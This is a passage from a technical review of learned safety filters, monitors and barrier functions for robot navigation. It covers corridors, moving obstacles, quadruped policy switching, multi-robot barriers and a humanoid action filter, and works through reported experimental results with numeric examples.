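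Xiong and colleagues regard the attacks that succeeded as unrealistically strong. That seems right for the attacks on actions, which changed them by up to 80% of their maximum. An error of 4 centimetres in a robot's estimate of its own position is not extraordinary, but the attack is unrealistic because every error pushes in the worst direction. The tests also show that the monitor depends on the same measurements as the policy, so a faulty sensor can mislead both. The later paper contains no such tests for the car or the quadruped.

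### Narrow corridors and moving hazards

Angulo and colleagues also tried the later monitor in corridors, with a simulated vehicle that steers like a car. On routes of 10 to 20 metres with at most one turn, the vehicle reached the goal in 60% of runs and collided in 24%. On routes of 20 to 30 metres with two turns in narrow corridors, it reached the goal in 16% and collided in 78%. With SPEIS, which observes obstacles and learns to keep its distance from them, the vehicle collided in 1% of runs on the shorter routes and 2% on the longer ones.

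They give two reasons for the collisions. The planner, RRT*, drew paths with corners that the vehicle could not drive, which is the U-turn problem the monitor was meant to solve. Also, only very small circles fit into the corridors, so the vehicle had to follow these paths almost exactly. A third planner in the same test supports this explanation. It built its paths only from curves that a car can drive and reached every goal without a collision, although it passed very close to the obstacles and did not have to control acceleration.

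If the monitor had stopped the vehicle whenever no circle was clear, many of the collisions might have been delays instead. But the vehicle needs room to stop, and the Lyapunov function describes only how the policy approaches a target. Placing the target at the vehicle's current position would not solve this, because a fast vehicle would overshoot it and so would still need a circle of some size.

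All of these tests used fixed obstacles, and the monitor relies on this when it checks a circle once for the whole trip to a target. If a person is walking toward the circle, it may be clear when checked but occupied before the robot arrives. Checking again at every step helps only if the robot can still get out of the way. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) considers the states in which a mobile robot can no longer avoid a collision by braking or steering. With a fixed obstacle, the set of these states grows roughly with the braking distance. With a crossing obstacle, it also depends on the relative motion of the robot and the obstacle, which cannot be determined from the distance between them. The paper therefore learns a safety function from the robot's current local observations or from the tracked states of the obstacles.

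*REASAN* (2025) also separates the goal-seeking policy from the safety component, but it uses no map. Its legged robot measures the distance to its surroundings along a set of rays. A trained network called the safety shield runs throughout the navigation policy's training, so the policy does not have to learn additional avoidance behaviour. Training uses fixed obstacles and up to nine moving ones, which appear at random around the robot.

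## Training a barrier network together with the policy

The waypoint monitor fails in narrow corridors partly because only small circles fit between two walls. A barrier function's safe set can follow the walls, but a network that represents the function has to learn where the hazards are. Several research groups train this network in the same loop as the policy. They train the policy to keep the barrier function non-negative and the network to identify the states from which the policy can stay safe.

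### Losses on safe states, unsafe states and transitions

A barrier network h takes the state and returns one number. Its training data are states labelled safe or unsafe, and transitions from one state to the next. Ravula and Ramesh (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, train a barrier for a robot arm's planner by minimising the sum of three averages:

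- over safe states, max(0, m − h(s));
- over unsafe states, max(0, h(s) + m);
- over transitions, max(0, (1 − α)h(s_t) − h(s_{t+1})).

The margin m is 1, so h should be at least 1 on safe states and at most −1 on unsafe ones. A safe state with h = 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, and an unsafe state with h = −0.7 adds 0.3. With α = 0.2, a step from h = 1 to h = 0.5 also adds 0.3, because the barrier rule lets h fall only to 0.8. The margin rules out the zero function, which could satisfy the Lyapunov risk but here adds 1 to the loss for every labelled state.

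The safe label can make the two losses conflict. The robot half a unit from the wall at speed 1.2 has not hit anything, but even full braking can't prevent a collision. If this state is labelled safe in the training data, the first loss pushes h up to 1. The transition loss pushes h below zero, because a path that obeys the rule can't lead from a positive h to a collision, so no network can bring both losses to zero. In *NLBAC*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2025) criticise many earlier barrier networks for depending on precise labels when those labels often come from rough human demonstrations.

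Even a total loss of zero would not prove that the robot is safe, because violations can lie between the sampled states. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) presents an early method that also trains a policy. Its initial losses would require searching whole regions for violations, which may be intractable for large networks, so the method averages over sampled states instead and then needs a separate verification step.

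### How the barrier changes the policy

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, train the barrier and the policy together without a model of the robot. They fit the barrier to transitions that the policy collects, and they extend the transition loss from one step to several. Applying the barrier rule n times gives

h(s_{t+n}) ≥ (1 − α)ⁿ h(s_t).

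With α = 0.1, h must keep at least 35% of its value over ten steps. Under a one-step loss, a collision at first lowers h only at the state just before it, and further training passes the correction back one state at a time. A ten-step loss compares a much earlier state directly with the collision, but the comparison is noisier because the outcome depends on ten actions, some of them random. Yang and colleagues describe the multi-step loss as a balance between bias and variance, and report that it improved the policy's safety and performance.

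The policy then has to satisfy the multi-step condition while it maximises reward. Because the program has no model, it reweights the transitions it already has. In the one-step case, the weight is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If an action violated the condition by 0.3 and an update lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the weight is 0.4 and the violation now counts as 0.12. The policy can therefore reduce violations by making the actions that caused them less likely.

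Yang and colleagues tested the method on classic control tasks, on collision avoidance in Safety Gym and on road traffic in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They report near-zero violations and high performance compared with the baselines. On several tasks the learned barrier also identified the feasible region. This matters because a barrier could keep violations low by ruling out most of the space, including states from which the robot could still stay safe. However, the method did not eliminate violations entirely, and it does not prove that the barrier holds between samples.

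A policy that gathers its own training data may have accidents while it learns. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, try to avoid them with a learned model of the dynamics. Their algorithm repeatedly enlarges the certified region, improves the policy, collects data inside the region and refines the model. On simple tasks with two to four state variables, it had no violations during training, whereas earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent rewards. The certificate is only as reliable as the model's estimates of its own errors, and Luo and Ma do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee.

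Certificated Actor-Critic (2025), a hierarchical navigation method, instead uses a barrier to shape the reward. Kushwaha and Biron say this kind of shaping is simple to add to existing algorithms but sensitive to the weight on the barrier term.

### A barrier computed from the policy's future

In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) train a barrier network without labeling states as safe or unsafe. Their method, DGPPO, uses the safety value Z^π, which is the worst constraint violation still to come under the current policy π. This value can't rise along the policy's path, so h = −Z^π can't fall, and they prove that h is a discrete-time control barrier function. The network therefore only has to predict Z^π for the current policy.

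This barrier depends on the policy. In the wall example, the robot at p = 0.5 with speed 0.8 collides if its policy brakes at half strength, but not if it brakes fully. A barrier trained while the policy braked at half strength would wrongly forbid this state once the policy learns to brake fully. Under certain assumptions, Zhao, Miao and colleagues prove for a related barrier that the set of states where the policy stays safe grows as training proceeds.

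DGPPO puts the barrier rule into the policy's training instead of using a safety filter, which would have to know the dynamics to predict h after each possible action. For each step, it computes the violation c with the same formula as the transition loss. Because c is never negative, a margin in one state can't cancel a violation in another. For example, if one step satisfies the rule with 0.3 to spare and another breaks it by 0.2, the plain average is −0.05, which looks acceptable. Setting negative values to zero makes the average 0.1.

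If c is zero, the program adjusts the policy to do the task better. If c is positive, it ignores the task for that step and makes the action less likely, in proportion to νc. The weight ν starts at 1 and doubles halfway through the training updates and again three quarters of the way through. CRPO, one of the methods in the CRAX comparison, chooses between task and safety once for the whole update, so a single unsafe state can prevent the update from using task information from the safe states.

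The proof requires a deterministic policy, but the policy has to vary its actions randomly to learn. DGPPO therefore simulates two sets of runs, using random actions to learn the task and deterministic actions to learn the barrier. When Zhang, So and colleagues trained the barrier on the random runs instead, both task performance and safety got worse, so the extra simulation seems worthwhile.

### From three robots to any number

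When several robots share a space, each one is a moving obstacle for the others. A barrier that takes the states of all of them as input works only for the number it was trained on. DGPPO gives every robot the same barrier network, which uses only what that robot observes within its sensing radius. For robot i, the network has the form

h_i = F( Σ_j w_ij G(o_ij), H(y_i) ),

where o_ij describes a neighbour j, y_i describes the obstacles and the goal, and F, G and H are learned functions. The sum can have two terms or twenty, so the same network can handle any number of neighbours.

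The barrier for the whole team is the smallest h_i. If every robot's h_i keeps at least the fraction 1 − α of its value at each step, the smallest does too, and no robot ever leaves its safe set. This holds for any number of robots, so a function that satisfies the condition for every robot can be reused for a larger team.

A robot could still break the rule just by coming into range. Suppose h_i is 0.5 and α is 0.3, so the next value must be at least 0.35. If the robot's arrival immediately lowered h_i to 0.2, that would break the rule even though neither robot had made a dangerous move. The weight w_ij should therefore be close to zero for distant neighbours and grow as they approach. DGPPO learns such weights from data using a network structure called graph attention, but it does not force them to zero at the edge of the sensing range.

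The method also assumes that a robot's local observations are enough to predict the worst harm ahead. For example, two robots that can brake at a rate of 1 and detect each other at a distance of 1 can just avoid a head-on collision at speed 1, since each needs a distance of 0.5 to stop. At speed 1.2 they need a total of 1.44, so they are bound to collide by the time they detect each other. No barrier based on local observations can prevent this unless it also keeps the robots slow when no other robot is in sight.

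Zhang, So and colleagues tested DGPPO on seven simulated tasks, mostly with three robots. In four of the tasks, the robots detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with a laser. They compared DGPPO with a penalty method using several weights and a Lagrange multiplier method using several settings. They trained every method three times per task and tested each trained policy from 32 starting positions. DGPPO kept nearly 100% of the robots safe for the whole run and did the task better than any other method that was about as safe. It used the same settings for every task, whereas most baseline settings favoured either safety or task performance.

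On one task, DGPPO performed about as well with five and seven robots as with three. The penalty method with a rising weight was mostly safe with five robots but not with seven. Seven is still a small team, whereas the theory covers any number of robots.

When Zhang, So and colleagues also replaced the learned barrier with the plain harm function, which measures only present danger, the safety rate on an object-moving task fell by about 15%. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover random disturbances and requires the barrier condition to hold at all states, which is hard to achieve by learning.

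### Training in sequence instead

Co-training lets the barrier adapt as the policy changes. In an example without co-training, Ravula and Ramesh collected transitions from a robot arm planner that ignored obstacles, trained a barrier on them, and then used the barrier to correct the same planner. The arm reached its target without a collision in 75.6% of trials with one fixed obstacle and 83.8% with four possible obstacle positions, but only 33.0% with random obstacles.

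In the random trials, h averaged −0.28 before correction. With α = 0.05, the rule then requires only that the next value be at least −0.27, so the barrier hardly corrects the arm. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this to a mismatch between the training data and the states that the corrected planner visits. They suggest, but have not tested, collecting new transitions with the corrected planner, which would be a step toward co-training. They also blame the greater variety of obstacles and too few training examples, so the order of training may explain only part of the drop.

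Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, argue for training the networks in sequence. They first train a model of a vehicle's dynamics, then a policy that imitates an expert on an empty track, and finally a barrier. They freeze each network before training the next, so they can check each one separately. No training loss has to trade safety against progress, because a safety filter enforces the barrier during operation.

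Each state's label comes from simulating 22 emergency manoeuvres from that state with the learned dynamics, using different combinations of braking, steering and acceleration. The label is positive if at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision for 1.5 seconds. It therefore approximates the best possible safety value, Z*, rather than the value Z^π of a particular policy, and it does not change when the policy does. Among states outside any obstacle, 0.34% are labelled unsafe at speeds below 1 metre per second, and 4.37% at speeds above 4 metres per second.

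In separate checks, the dynamics model's predicted position was typically off by 8.5 centimetres after one second. The obstacle barrier accepted 1.70% of the unsafe states not used in training. Requiring h ≥ 0.2 instead of h ≥ 0 reduced this to zero in the sample.

The filter is called "integral" because it sets how fast the command changes rather than the command itself. This keeps the calculation a quadratic program even when acceleration is not a linear function of the command. Vamsi and colleagues compared the filter with SABLAS, a 2022 method that trains the policy and the certificate together, on SABLAS's own benchmark.

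| Method | Safe | Reached the goal | Kept within actuator limits | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in sequence | 100% | 71% | 100% | 16,758 |
| SABLAS, trained jointly | 98.49% | 89% | 53.38% | 11,474 |

(The paper gives these rates for 100 episodes, but 53.38% of 100 is not a whole number, so they may count something smaller than an episode.)

Vamsi and colleagues attribute SABLAS's higher goal rate and lower cost to joint training. Their method scores perfectly on actuator limits because its filter treats the limits as hard bounds, whereas SABLAS only penalises violations during training. The order of training has little to do with this result, since a co-trained barrier could also be used in a filter with hard bounds, but the comparison does not include one.

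A second test simulated a small racing car on a cluttered track 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. The table shows results for 200 new layouts at a speed of 4 metres per second. The MPPI planner repeatedly simulates random sequences of commands and gives the most weight to the best ones.

| Controller | Succeeded | Crashed or left the track | Stalled | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
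| Planner with a barrier from a simplified vehicle model | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |
| Planner with the learned barrier | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Imitation policy with the learned barrier | 155 | 1 | 44 | 0 |

The filter also worked on slippery ground. With 30% less grip than the networks had been trained for, the planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 layouts without the filter and on 1 with it. But at 6 metres per second, the front tyres lost their grip and the filter steered the car into the wall.

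No co-trained method took part in the race, so the results show that training in sequence can work, but not that it works better than co-training. Other evidence also suggests that co-training isn't always necessary. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Weiye Zhao and colleagues, 2022) constructs a barrier by querying a simulator, and reports no violations in Safety Gym and about 95% of the reward of leading safe methods.

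The case for training in sequence is strongest when a short list of manoeuvres covers the useful ways out of danger. For the car, the labels stopped changing once the list reached 18 manoeuvres. Such a list is harder to write for a walking robot that might trip, and if it omits the best escape, the barrier will exclude states from which the robot could have recovered. Co-training needs no list, but its barrier can only allow states from which the policy being trained can recover.

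### Stuck behind an obstacle

In the race, adding the learned barrier to the planner removed 12 unsafe runs but added 11 stalls. A robot is in deadlock if it stays safe but stops permanently before reaching its goal.

In the simplest case, a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (0, 0), directly between the robot's start at (−3, 0) and its goal at (3, 0). The robot can set its velocity directly, and its policy always drives it straight at the goal at speed 1. Let h be the robot's distance from the edge of the disc. With a gain of 1, the barrier rule caps the approach speed at h.

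The robot drives at full speed until h = 1, then slows to 0.5 at h = 0.5 and to 0.1 at h = 0.1. It gets ever closer to the disc but never touches it or goes around it, so it stays deadlocked even though the barrier condition always holds. The filter always picks the permitted action nearest to the proposal, which here is the same forward movement at a lower speed. Adding a sideways movement would take the action farther from the proposal.

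With a disc, a small disturbance is enough to free the robot. If the robot is at the edge and one degree off the line, the proposed velocity has a small sideways component, which the filter does not change. The robot then slides around the disc, slowly at first, and takes about 6 time units to get a quarter of the way round, compared with 1.6 at full speed. A wide, flat wall is worse because if a disturbance moves the robot to the left, the goal is then slightly to its right, and the policy brings it back to where it was stuck.

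When no action passes the safety test, a common remedy is to add slack variables, which let the filter relax the barrier rule for a penalty. Kushwaha and Biron warn that slack variables make safety a matter of degree, need tuning and can hide errors in the model. Slack variables don't help the robot at the disc, because standing still already passes the test. Relaxing the rule would only let the robot creep into the obstacle.

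A better remedy for this robot is to change the actions the policy proposes. Zhang, So and colleagues point out that a filter accounts only for the immediate change to the action, whereas DGPPO trains the policy on the cost of the whole run. The policy can then learn to start a detour early, because waiting at an obstacle adds to that cost. In the race, the imitation policy had never encountered an obstacle, and it stalled 44 times with the filter, compared with 31 for the planner. Vamsi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the filter with a planner that accounts for obstacles, but they list deadlock as an open problem.

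Another option is to switch policies when progress and safety conflict. For tasks with a known barrier, Zhao, Miao and colleagues train a backup policy with only the safety constraint. It takes over in states where moving toward the goal would immediately break that constraint, and explores from there. Dawson and colleagues' lidar-based hybrid controller (2022) also switches modes when the robot gets stuck. Slides from MIT show barrier and Lyapunov functions that take lidar measurements directly as input. Such functions can be used together to detect a deadlock, because during a deadlock the Lyapunov function stops falling while the barrier function stays non-negative.

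The controller must also avoid switching back too soon. For example, a robot may be stuck at the middle of a thin wall 10 metres wide, with the goal 3 metres directly behind it on the other side. The robot has to move to the end of the wall, 5.8 metres from the goal, before it can get any closer. If the original policy regained control halfway along, it would drive straight back to the middle. The second mode has to stay in control until the robot has passed the end of the wall.

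## Switching a running quadruped to a recovery policy

Switching between policies can also protect a robot from collisions at high speed. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang et al., 2024) describes such a system for the Unitree Go1, a quadruped weighing about 12 kilograms, which reached 3.1 metres per second in tests. Earlier legged robots that avoided obstacles mostly stayed below 1 metre per second.

An agile policy controls the quadruped as it runs toward the goal. A value network, trained on that policy's runs, predicts whether the robot will arrive without a collision. If the network predicts that it won't, a recovery policy takes over and follows a velocity command chosen to restore safety.

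The agile policy itself learns some collision avoidance. He and colleagues trained it with PPO among simulated cylinders, with a penalty of 100 for each collision and rewards for being at the goal when time runs out and for running fast. The monitor guards against the collisions that this penalty does not prevent.

### The reach-avoid value

The safety value Z^π is the worst harm a policy will meet, so a robot that never moves can have an excellent one. The reach-avoid value V also requires the robot to arrive. Let ℓ(s) be the harm in state s, as before, and let g(s) be positive until the robot is within half a metre of its goal. For a fixed policy that starts from s_0 = s,

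V(s) = min over k ≥ 0 of max{ g(s_k), ℓ(s_0), …, ℓ(s_k) }.

V is zero or negative exactly when the robot reaches its goal without the harm ℓ rising above zero on the way. Suppose g falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.2 and −0.3 over four states, while ℓ is −1, −0.4, −0.6 and −1. The maximum is smallest when taken up to the last state, so V is −0.3. If the robot had hit something at the second state, with ℓ = +1, the smallest maximum would be the one at the start, and V would be 0.9. V would also be 0.9 if the robot had stood still.

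The value follows from the value of the next state s′:

V(s) = max{ ℓ(s), min{ g(s), V(s′) } }.

This rule alone does not determine V. For a robot that stands still forever with ℓ = −1 and g = 0.5, any number from −1 to 0.5 satisfies it, including −0.7, which would mean that the robot arrives. He and colleagues therefore use a discounted rule from earlier work on reach-avoid problems:

V(s) = γ max{ ℓ(s), min{ g(s), V(s′) } } + (1 − γ) max{ ℓ(s), g(s) }.

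For the standing robot, 0.5 is now the only solution. The second maximum is never smaller than the first, so discounting can only raise V and make the monitor more cautious. (The paper calls the discounted value an under-approximation, but discounting shrinks the set of states that count as safe, not the value.) With γ = 0.999999 the effect is tiny. The program also sets the value after an episode's last step to infinity, so a robot that has not arrived by then counts as having failed.

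### A value for one policy

To train the value network, He and colleagues ran the finished agile policy for 200,000 simulated episodes and fitted V to the recorded steps, which took about 40 minutes. The network's inputs are the robot's linear and angular velocity, the position of the goal and 11 distances to obstacles. They left out the joint angles, which would add many inputs and matter less for reaching the goal.

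Learning the value under the best possible policy would be harder. The update would have to replace V(s′) with the lowest value that any action could lead to, which means searching over sets of 12 joint targets. Such a search also tends to pick actions whose value the network underestimates. With a single policy, the next state is already in the recorded data, which stay the same throughout training.

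However, a positive V predicts failure only for the agile policy. Another policy might have coped, as with the robot that brakes too gently in front of the wall. V also goes out of date when the agile policy changes, or when the robot starts to move differently under the same policy.

### From depth image to joint targets

One control step goes as follows:

1. A network converts the latest image from a forward-facing depth camera into distances along 11 horizontal rays, spread over 90 degrees.
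2. The camera's motion tracking supplies the robot's velocity and the relative position of the goal.
3. The value network computes V. If V is below −0.05, the agile policy receives the ray distances, the goal, the time left and readings from the robot's body and joints, and outputs 12 joint targets.
4. If V is −0.05 or higher, the program searches for a safe velocity command, consisting of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The recovery policy, which does not observe obstacles, outputs 12 joint targets to follow that command.
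5. In both cases, a simple controller sets each motor's torque to 30 times the joint's distance from its target, minus 0.65 times the joint's speed.

The search in step 4 looks for the command that would bring the robot closest to its goal after 0.05 seconds, subject to

V(command, goal, ray distances) < −0.05.

The search for a command starts from the robot's present velocity and needs at most five gradient steps. The constraint uses the candidate command in place of the robot's actual velocity, so it tests whether the agile policy could finish safely if the robot were already moving at the commanded velocity. This assumes the recovery policy reaches that velocity almost at once. The agile policy takes over again as soon as V drops below −0.05.

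### Fewer collisions, more time-outs

He and colleagues tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres, half the length of the training area. They compared it with the agile policy alone and with a policy trained by PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The table shows averages over three training runs per method, each tested on 10,000 episodes. The speeds are from successful episodes only.

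| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy with monitor and recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 |
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 |
| PPO with multiplier | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 |
| PPO with multiplier, monitor and recovery | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 |

The monitor prevented about three quarters of the agile policy's collisions, but the success rate rose by only 1.8 percentage points because most of those episodes ended in time-outs instead. Time-outs are still preferable to collisions for a robot that could hurt someone. He et al. attribute the time-outs to dense obstacles that form dead ends. V may add to the problem because it is also positive when the agile policy would only get stuck, and the search may then find no acceptable command.

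The comparison with constrained reinforcement learning depends on the reward for speed, so He and colleagues also tested half and double that reward. The multiplier policy reached the goal most often with the doubled reward, in 82.5% of episodes, with 10.9% collisions and a mean speed of 1.69. With the halved reward, the monitored system did better on all three measures, reaching the goal in 85.8% of episodes, with 2.9% collisions and a mean speed of 1.87. However, He and colleagues trained the multiplier policy with a cost limit of zero. Under the usual update rule, the multiplier can then only rise, which may partly explain why that policy was slower.

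Varying the threshold between −0.001 and −0.1 had little effect on the collision rate, which ranged from 4.3% to 5.8% with no clear trend. This is probably because V is close to +1 for most runs that fail far from the goal and well below zero for runs that arrive, so few states have values near the threshold.

The definition of harm, ℓ, mattered more. When ℓ was +1 in a collision and −1 otherwise, the network missed dangers at the sides of obstacles. He and colleagues then relabelled the ten steps up to each collision so that ℓ rose evenly from −0.8 to 1. Without this change, the monitored robot collided in 14.7% of episodes.

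### The robot outside the simulator

All four networks ran on the Go1 without further training. In a dim, narrow corridor, a furnished hall and an open playground, the full system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each site. The agile policy alone ran faster but collided more often, and the multiplier policy was slower and less safe than the full system. In runs among moving people and objects, the monitored robot averaged 1.5 metres per second in a corridor, 2.1 in a hall and 2.3 outdoors, where it climbed a grassy slope. It also ran on icy snow and carried a 12-kilogram load.

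The robot's one collision in the corridor happened because the ray network missed an object in the dim light. The value network uses the same rays as the agile policy, so it could not correct this error. The camera also cannot detect anything that approaches from behind or the side.

The load and snow experiments were demonstrations rather than repeated tests, and a later study by the same group was less encouraging. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the original system and a successor, BAS, on a Go1. A trial succeeded if the robot ran to the goal and back without a collision.

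| Condition | Original system | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 5-kilogram load | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Wet grass slope | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Very slippery floor | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

With the 5-kilogram load, the original system could not make a 90-degree turn. BAS estimates the load, the friction and the shift in the robot's centre of mass from its recent motion, and passes these estimates to both the agile policy and the value network. A heavier load raises V, so the recovery policy takes over earlier. (The abstract reports a collision rate 2.36 times lower, but 2.36 is the ratio of the success rates. Failures were 3.5 times rarer.)

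Switching caused a problem for BAS because its estimator had learned only from motion under the agile policy, while the recent motion after a takeover came from both policies. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained the estimator further on runs that included takeovers, which reduced collisions in simulation from 3.1% to 1.1%.

Both systems trained their value networks only on fixed obstacles, and both are weak against fast-moving ones. He et al. showed their robot dodging people and a stroller, but they expect it to collide with objects that move faster than the robot can under its recovery policy. *REBot* (2025), which uses their system as a baseline, describes it as unable to handle dynamic obstacles at all.

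*Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026) also uses switching but bases it on the obstacle's speed, with ordinary avoidance for slow obstacles and a reflex for fast ones. A robot with wheeled legs evaded thrown boxes, sticks and kicks in 71% of 75 trials. An external motion-capture system measured the obstacles' positions and velocities, so the result doesn't show how well the robot would do with its own sensors.

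### Barriers computed from sensor data

Reachability values can also be used to correct a robot's actions instead of triggering a switch. Bojan Derajić's October 2026 dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, turns them into barrier functions that a safety filter can use in places the robot has never seen. Its reachability values assume the best possible policy, and a solver computes them in advance on a grid of states for thousands of simulated environments.

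On the robot, a large network reads each new map of nearby obstacles and outputs the weights of a small network, which the filter can evaluate 200 times a second. The barrier is

h(s) = c(s) − r(s), with r(s) ≥ 0,

where c is the distance to the nearest observed obstacle and r is the small network's output. In the earlier wall example, h = 1 − p − v²/2, so c is 1 − p and r is the braking distance, v²/2. Since r is never negative, a learning error cannot make h positive inside an observed obstacle. It can still make h positive in a state from which the robot can no longer stop.

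The first tests used fixed obstacles. A simulated ground robot moved at a constant 1 metre per second and could not stop. With the filter, a simple planner succeeded more often than any of the three unfiltered planners when it planned up to 20 steps ahead. At 30 steps, it matched the best of them. On a physical delivery robot, the filtered planner completed all ten obstacle layouts, while the unfiltered planners completed two, four and seven. A version that learned h directly, without the subtraction, also completed all ten.

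The quadrotor's underlying controller flew straight toward the goal and ignored obstacles, so the filter alone had to avoid them. It succeeded in 91.5% of 200 simulated flights, compared with 58.5% for a hand-tuned barrier based on distance. With obstacle sizes not seen in training, the rates were 90.5% and 45.0%. A small physical quadrotor with only four range sensors also avoided obstacles, but this was only a demonstration.

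For moving obstacles, Derajić computes the value for one robot and one obstacle, described by their relative position and motion. The obstacle may move in the worst possible way within set limits. This takes a single computation of about ten seconds and a few minutes of training, and the same barrier then serves every obstacle of that kind. The filter combines the values h₁ to h_m for m obstacles into

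h = −(1/β) ln( e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_m) ),

which is never larger than the smallest of them. For β = 4 and two obstacles with h = 0.5 each, the combined value is 0.33.

In simulations where pedestrians made no effort to avoid it, the filtered ground robot succeeded in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians and 82% with 15. The best of four planners succeeded in 64% of runs with 15. The quadrotor succeeded in every run with 5 pedestrians and in about 91% with 20, compared with 76% and 79% for two conventional barriers. In hardware tests, the delivery robot avoided pedestrians using its own sensors, and a small quadrotor got past five moving drones in a scenario where both conventional barriers led to collisions.

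These barriers have not been proven to satisfy the barrier condition everywhere. During the hardware runs, h briefly fell below zero, but a safety margin around the obstacles prevented contact. The combined barrier also does not account for cases where several pedestrians trap a robot that could have avoided each of them alone.

### Switching compared with correcting

None of these studies tests a switch and a filter on the same robot, so a comparison has to rest on how they work and on separate experiments. A filter has to compute how an action changes h. This is easy for Derajić's robots, whose equations of motion have three or four state variables, and a fifth method in the dissertation extends the approach to systems with up to 13. A running quadruped has no comparably simple equations at the level of its joints. A switch needs only a prediction of whether the current policy will fail,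 which He and colleagues could learn from recorded runs.

However, the takeover is more abrupt than a correction. He and colleagues trained the recovery policy on forward commands of up to 1.5 metres per second, so a takeover at 3 metres per second can mean hard braking, during which they allow the robot's knees to touch the ground. The system uses the same threshold for switching to the recovery policy and back, so the rule does not prevent the rapid switching that Hobbs and colleagues warn about. He and colleagues also reward the recovery policy for keeping a suitable posture, which is meant to smooth the return to the agile policy.

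The recovery policy also has to work from whatever state the robot is in at the switch. He et al. therefore started its training episodes at speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second and with the body tilted by up to 30 degrees. But the monitor never checks whether the recovery will succeed, unlike the backup switch that Hobbs et al. describe.

This matters most when an obstacle comes into view late. If V were exact and the robot could observe everything, V would be positive from the start of any run that would fail, and the recovery policy would have plenty of room. In practice, V often turns positive partway through a run, when something new appears in the rays, and by then the robot may be too close to stop.

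*REASAN* passes every velocity command through a safety shield that outputs a safer one, so it needs no takeovers or switching threshold. Its designers still had to decide when the shield should intervene. For example, the reward penalises the shield for reversing a command if a collision along the commanded direction is more than two seconds away.

In simulation with dense fixed and moving obstacles, the full REASAN system reached the goal in 79% of runs, compared with 47% for a single policy trained to do everything. On a physical Unitree Go2 limited to 2 metres per second, it had no collisions in four tests lasting three to four and a half minutes each. In three of those tests, a person was in the robot's way. The robot fell in another trial when a small box on a rod approached quickly from behind and above. The training had not included such obstacles, and REASAN has no separate monitor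 to detect that the shield is about to fail.

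## Correcting a humanoid's actions with a learned filter

A walking humanoid, like a running quadruped, has no simple equations that a filter could use to compute how an action affects its safety. Zhang and colleagues therefore train one network to predict the harm that follows from an action and another to correct the action. Their system, FAITH, controls all 29 joints of a Unitree G1 humanoid and is meant to keep every part of the robot's body out of regions that might contain a person.

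During operation, FAITH runs only two networks, a task policy that proposes an action and a filter that corrects it. Training also uses a safety critic and a backup policy.

### The safety critic and the backup policy

The safety value Z*(s) shows whether a state is feasible, but not which actions are safe there. The safety critic therefore takes the action as a second input. Z*(s, a) is the worst harm the robot will meet if it takes action a now and the least harmful actions from then on. If ℓ(s) is the harm in state s and s′ is the next state, then

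Z*(s, a) = max{ ℓ(s), min over a′ of Z*(s′, a′) }.

An action is safe if Z*(s, a) ≤ 0. For the robot that approaches a wall from p = 0 at speed 1, Z* is −0.37 if it accelerates at +0.3 for 0.1 time units and −0.5 if it brakes fully, so both actions are safe.

Instead of searching for the minimum over all next actions, FAITH trains a backup policy μ to output the action with the lowest predicted harm. The critic Z learns to match the target

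(1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ ℓ(s), Z(s′, μ(s′)) },

with a discount factor γ below 1. FAITH needs the discount for the same reason as the quadruped's reach-avoid value, because the equation has many solutions without it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that repeated updates under the undiscounted rule need not settle on one answer, whereas the discounted rule has a single solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1.

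Discounting made the quadruped's monitor more cautious, but here it makes the critic underestimate harm, because it can only lower the target. Suppose harm is −1 until an unavoidable collision, where it is +0.5. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value k steps before the collision is −1 + 1.5 × 0.99^k. This is negative for k ≥ 41, so a filter that accepts all negative values would accept states 41 or more steps before the collision. Adding a safety margin, by accepting only values below −0.5, makes the filter reject these states up to 109 steps before the collision.

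The backup policy can also choose actions whose harm the critic underestimates. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the backup policy control the robot in some training runs, so that the critic learns the consequences of those actions. When they left these runs out, the share of safe runs on a simple braking task fell from 100% to 84% on average and varied widely between training runs.

### A network that makes the correction

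The filter network outputs a change to the proposed action a_prop, and the robot executes the changed action a, cut off at the action limits. Training minimises the average of

‖a − a_prop‖² + λ max(0, Z(s, a) + δ),

where δ is the safety margin. The weight λ starts small and grows during training. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalises actions that fail the test Z(s, a) ≤ −δ.

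For example, suppose the action a is one number between −1 and 1, the policy proposes 0.6, the predicted harm is a − 0.2 and the margin is zero. Actions up to 0.2 are safe. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at a = 0.4, which is still unsafe. When λ is 0.8 or more, the loss is lowest at 0.2, the nearest safe action, so the filter gives the same answer as a projection.

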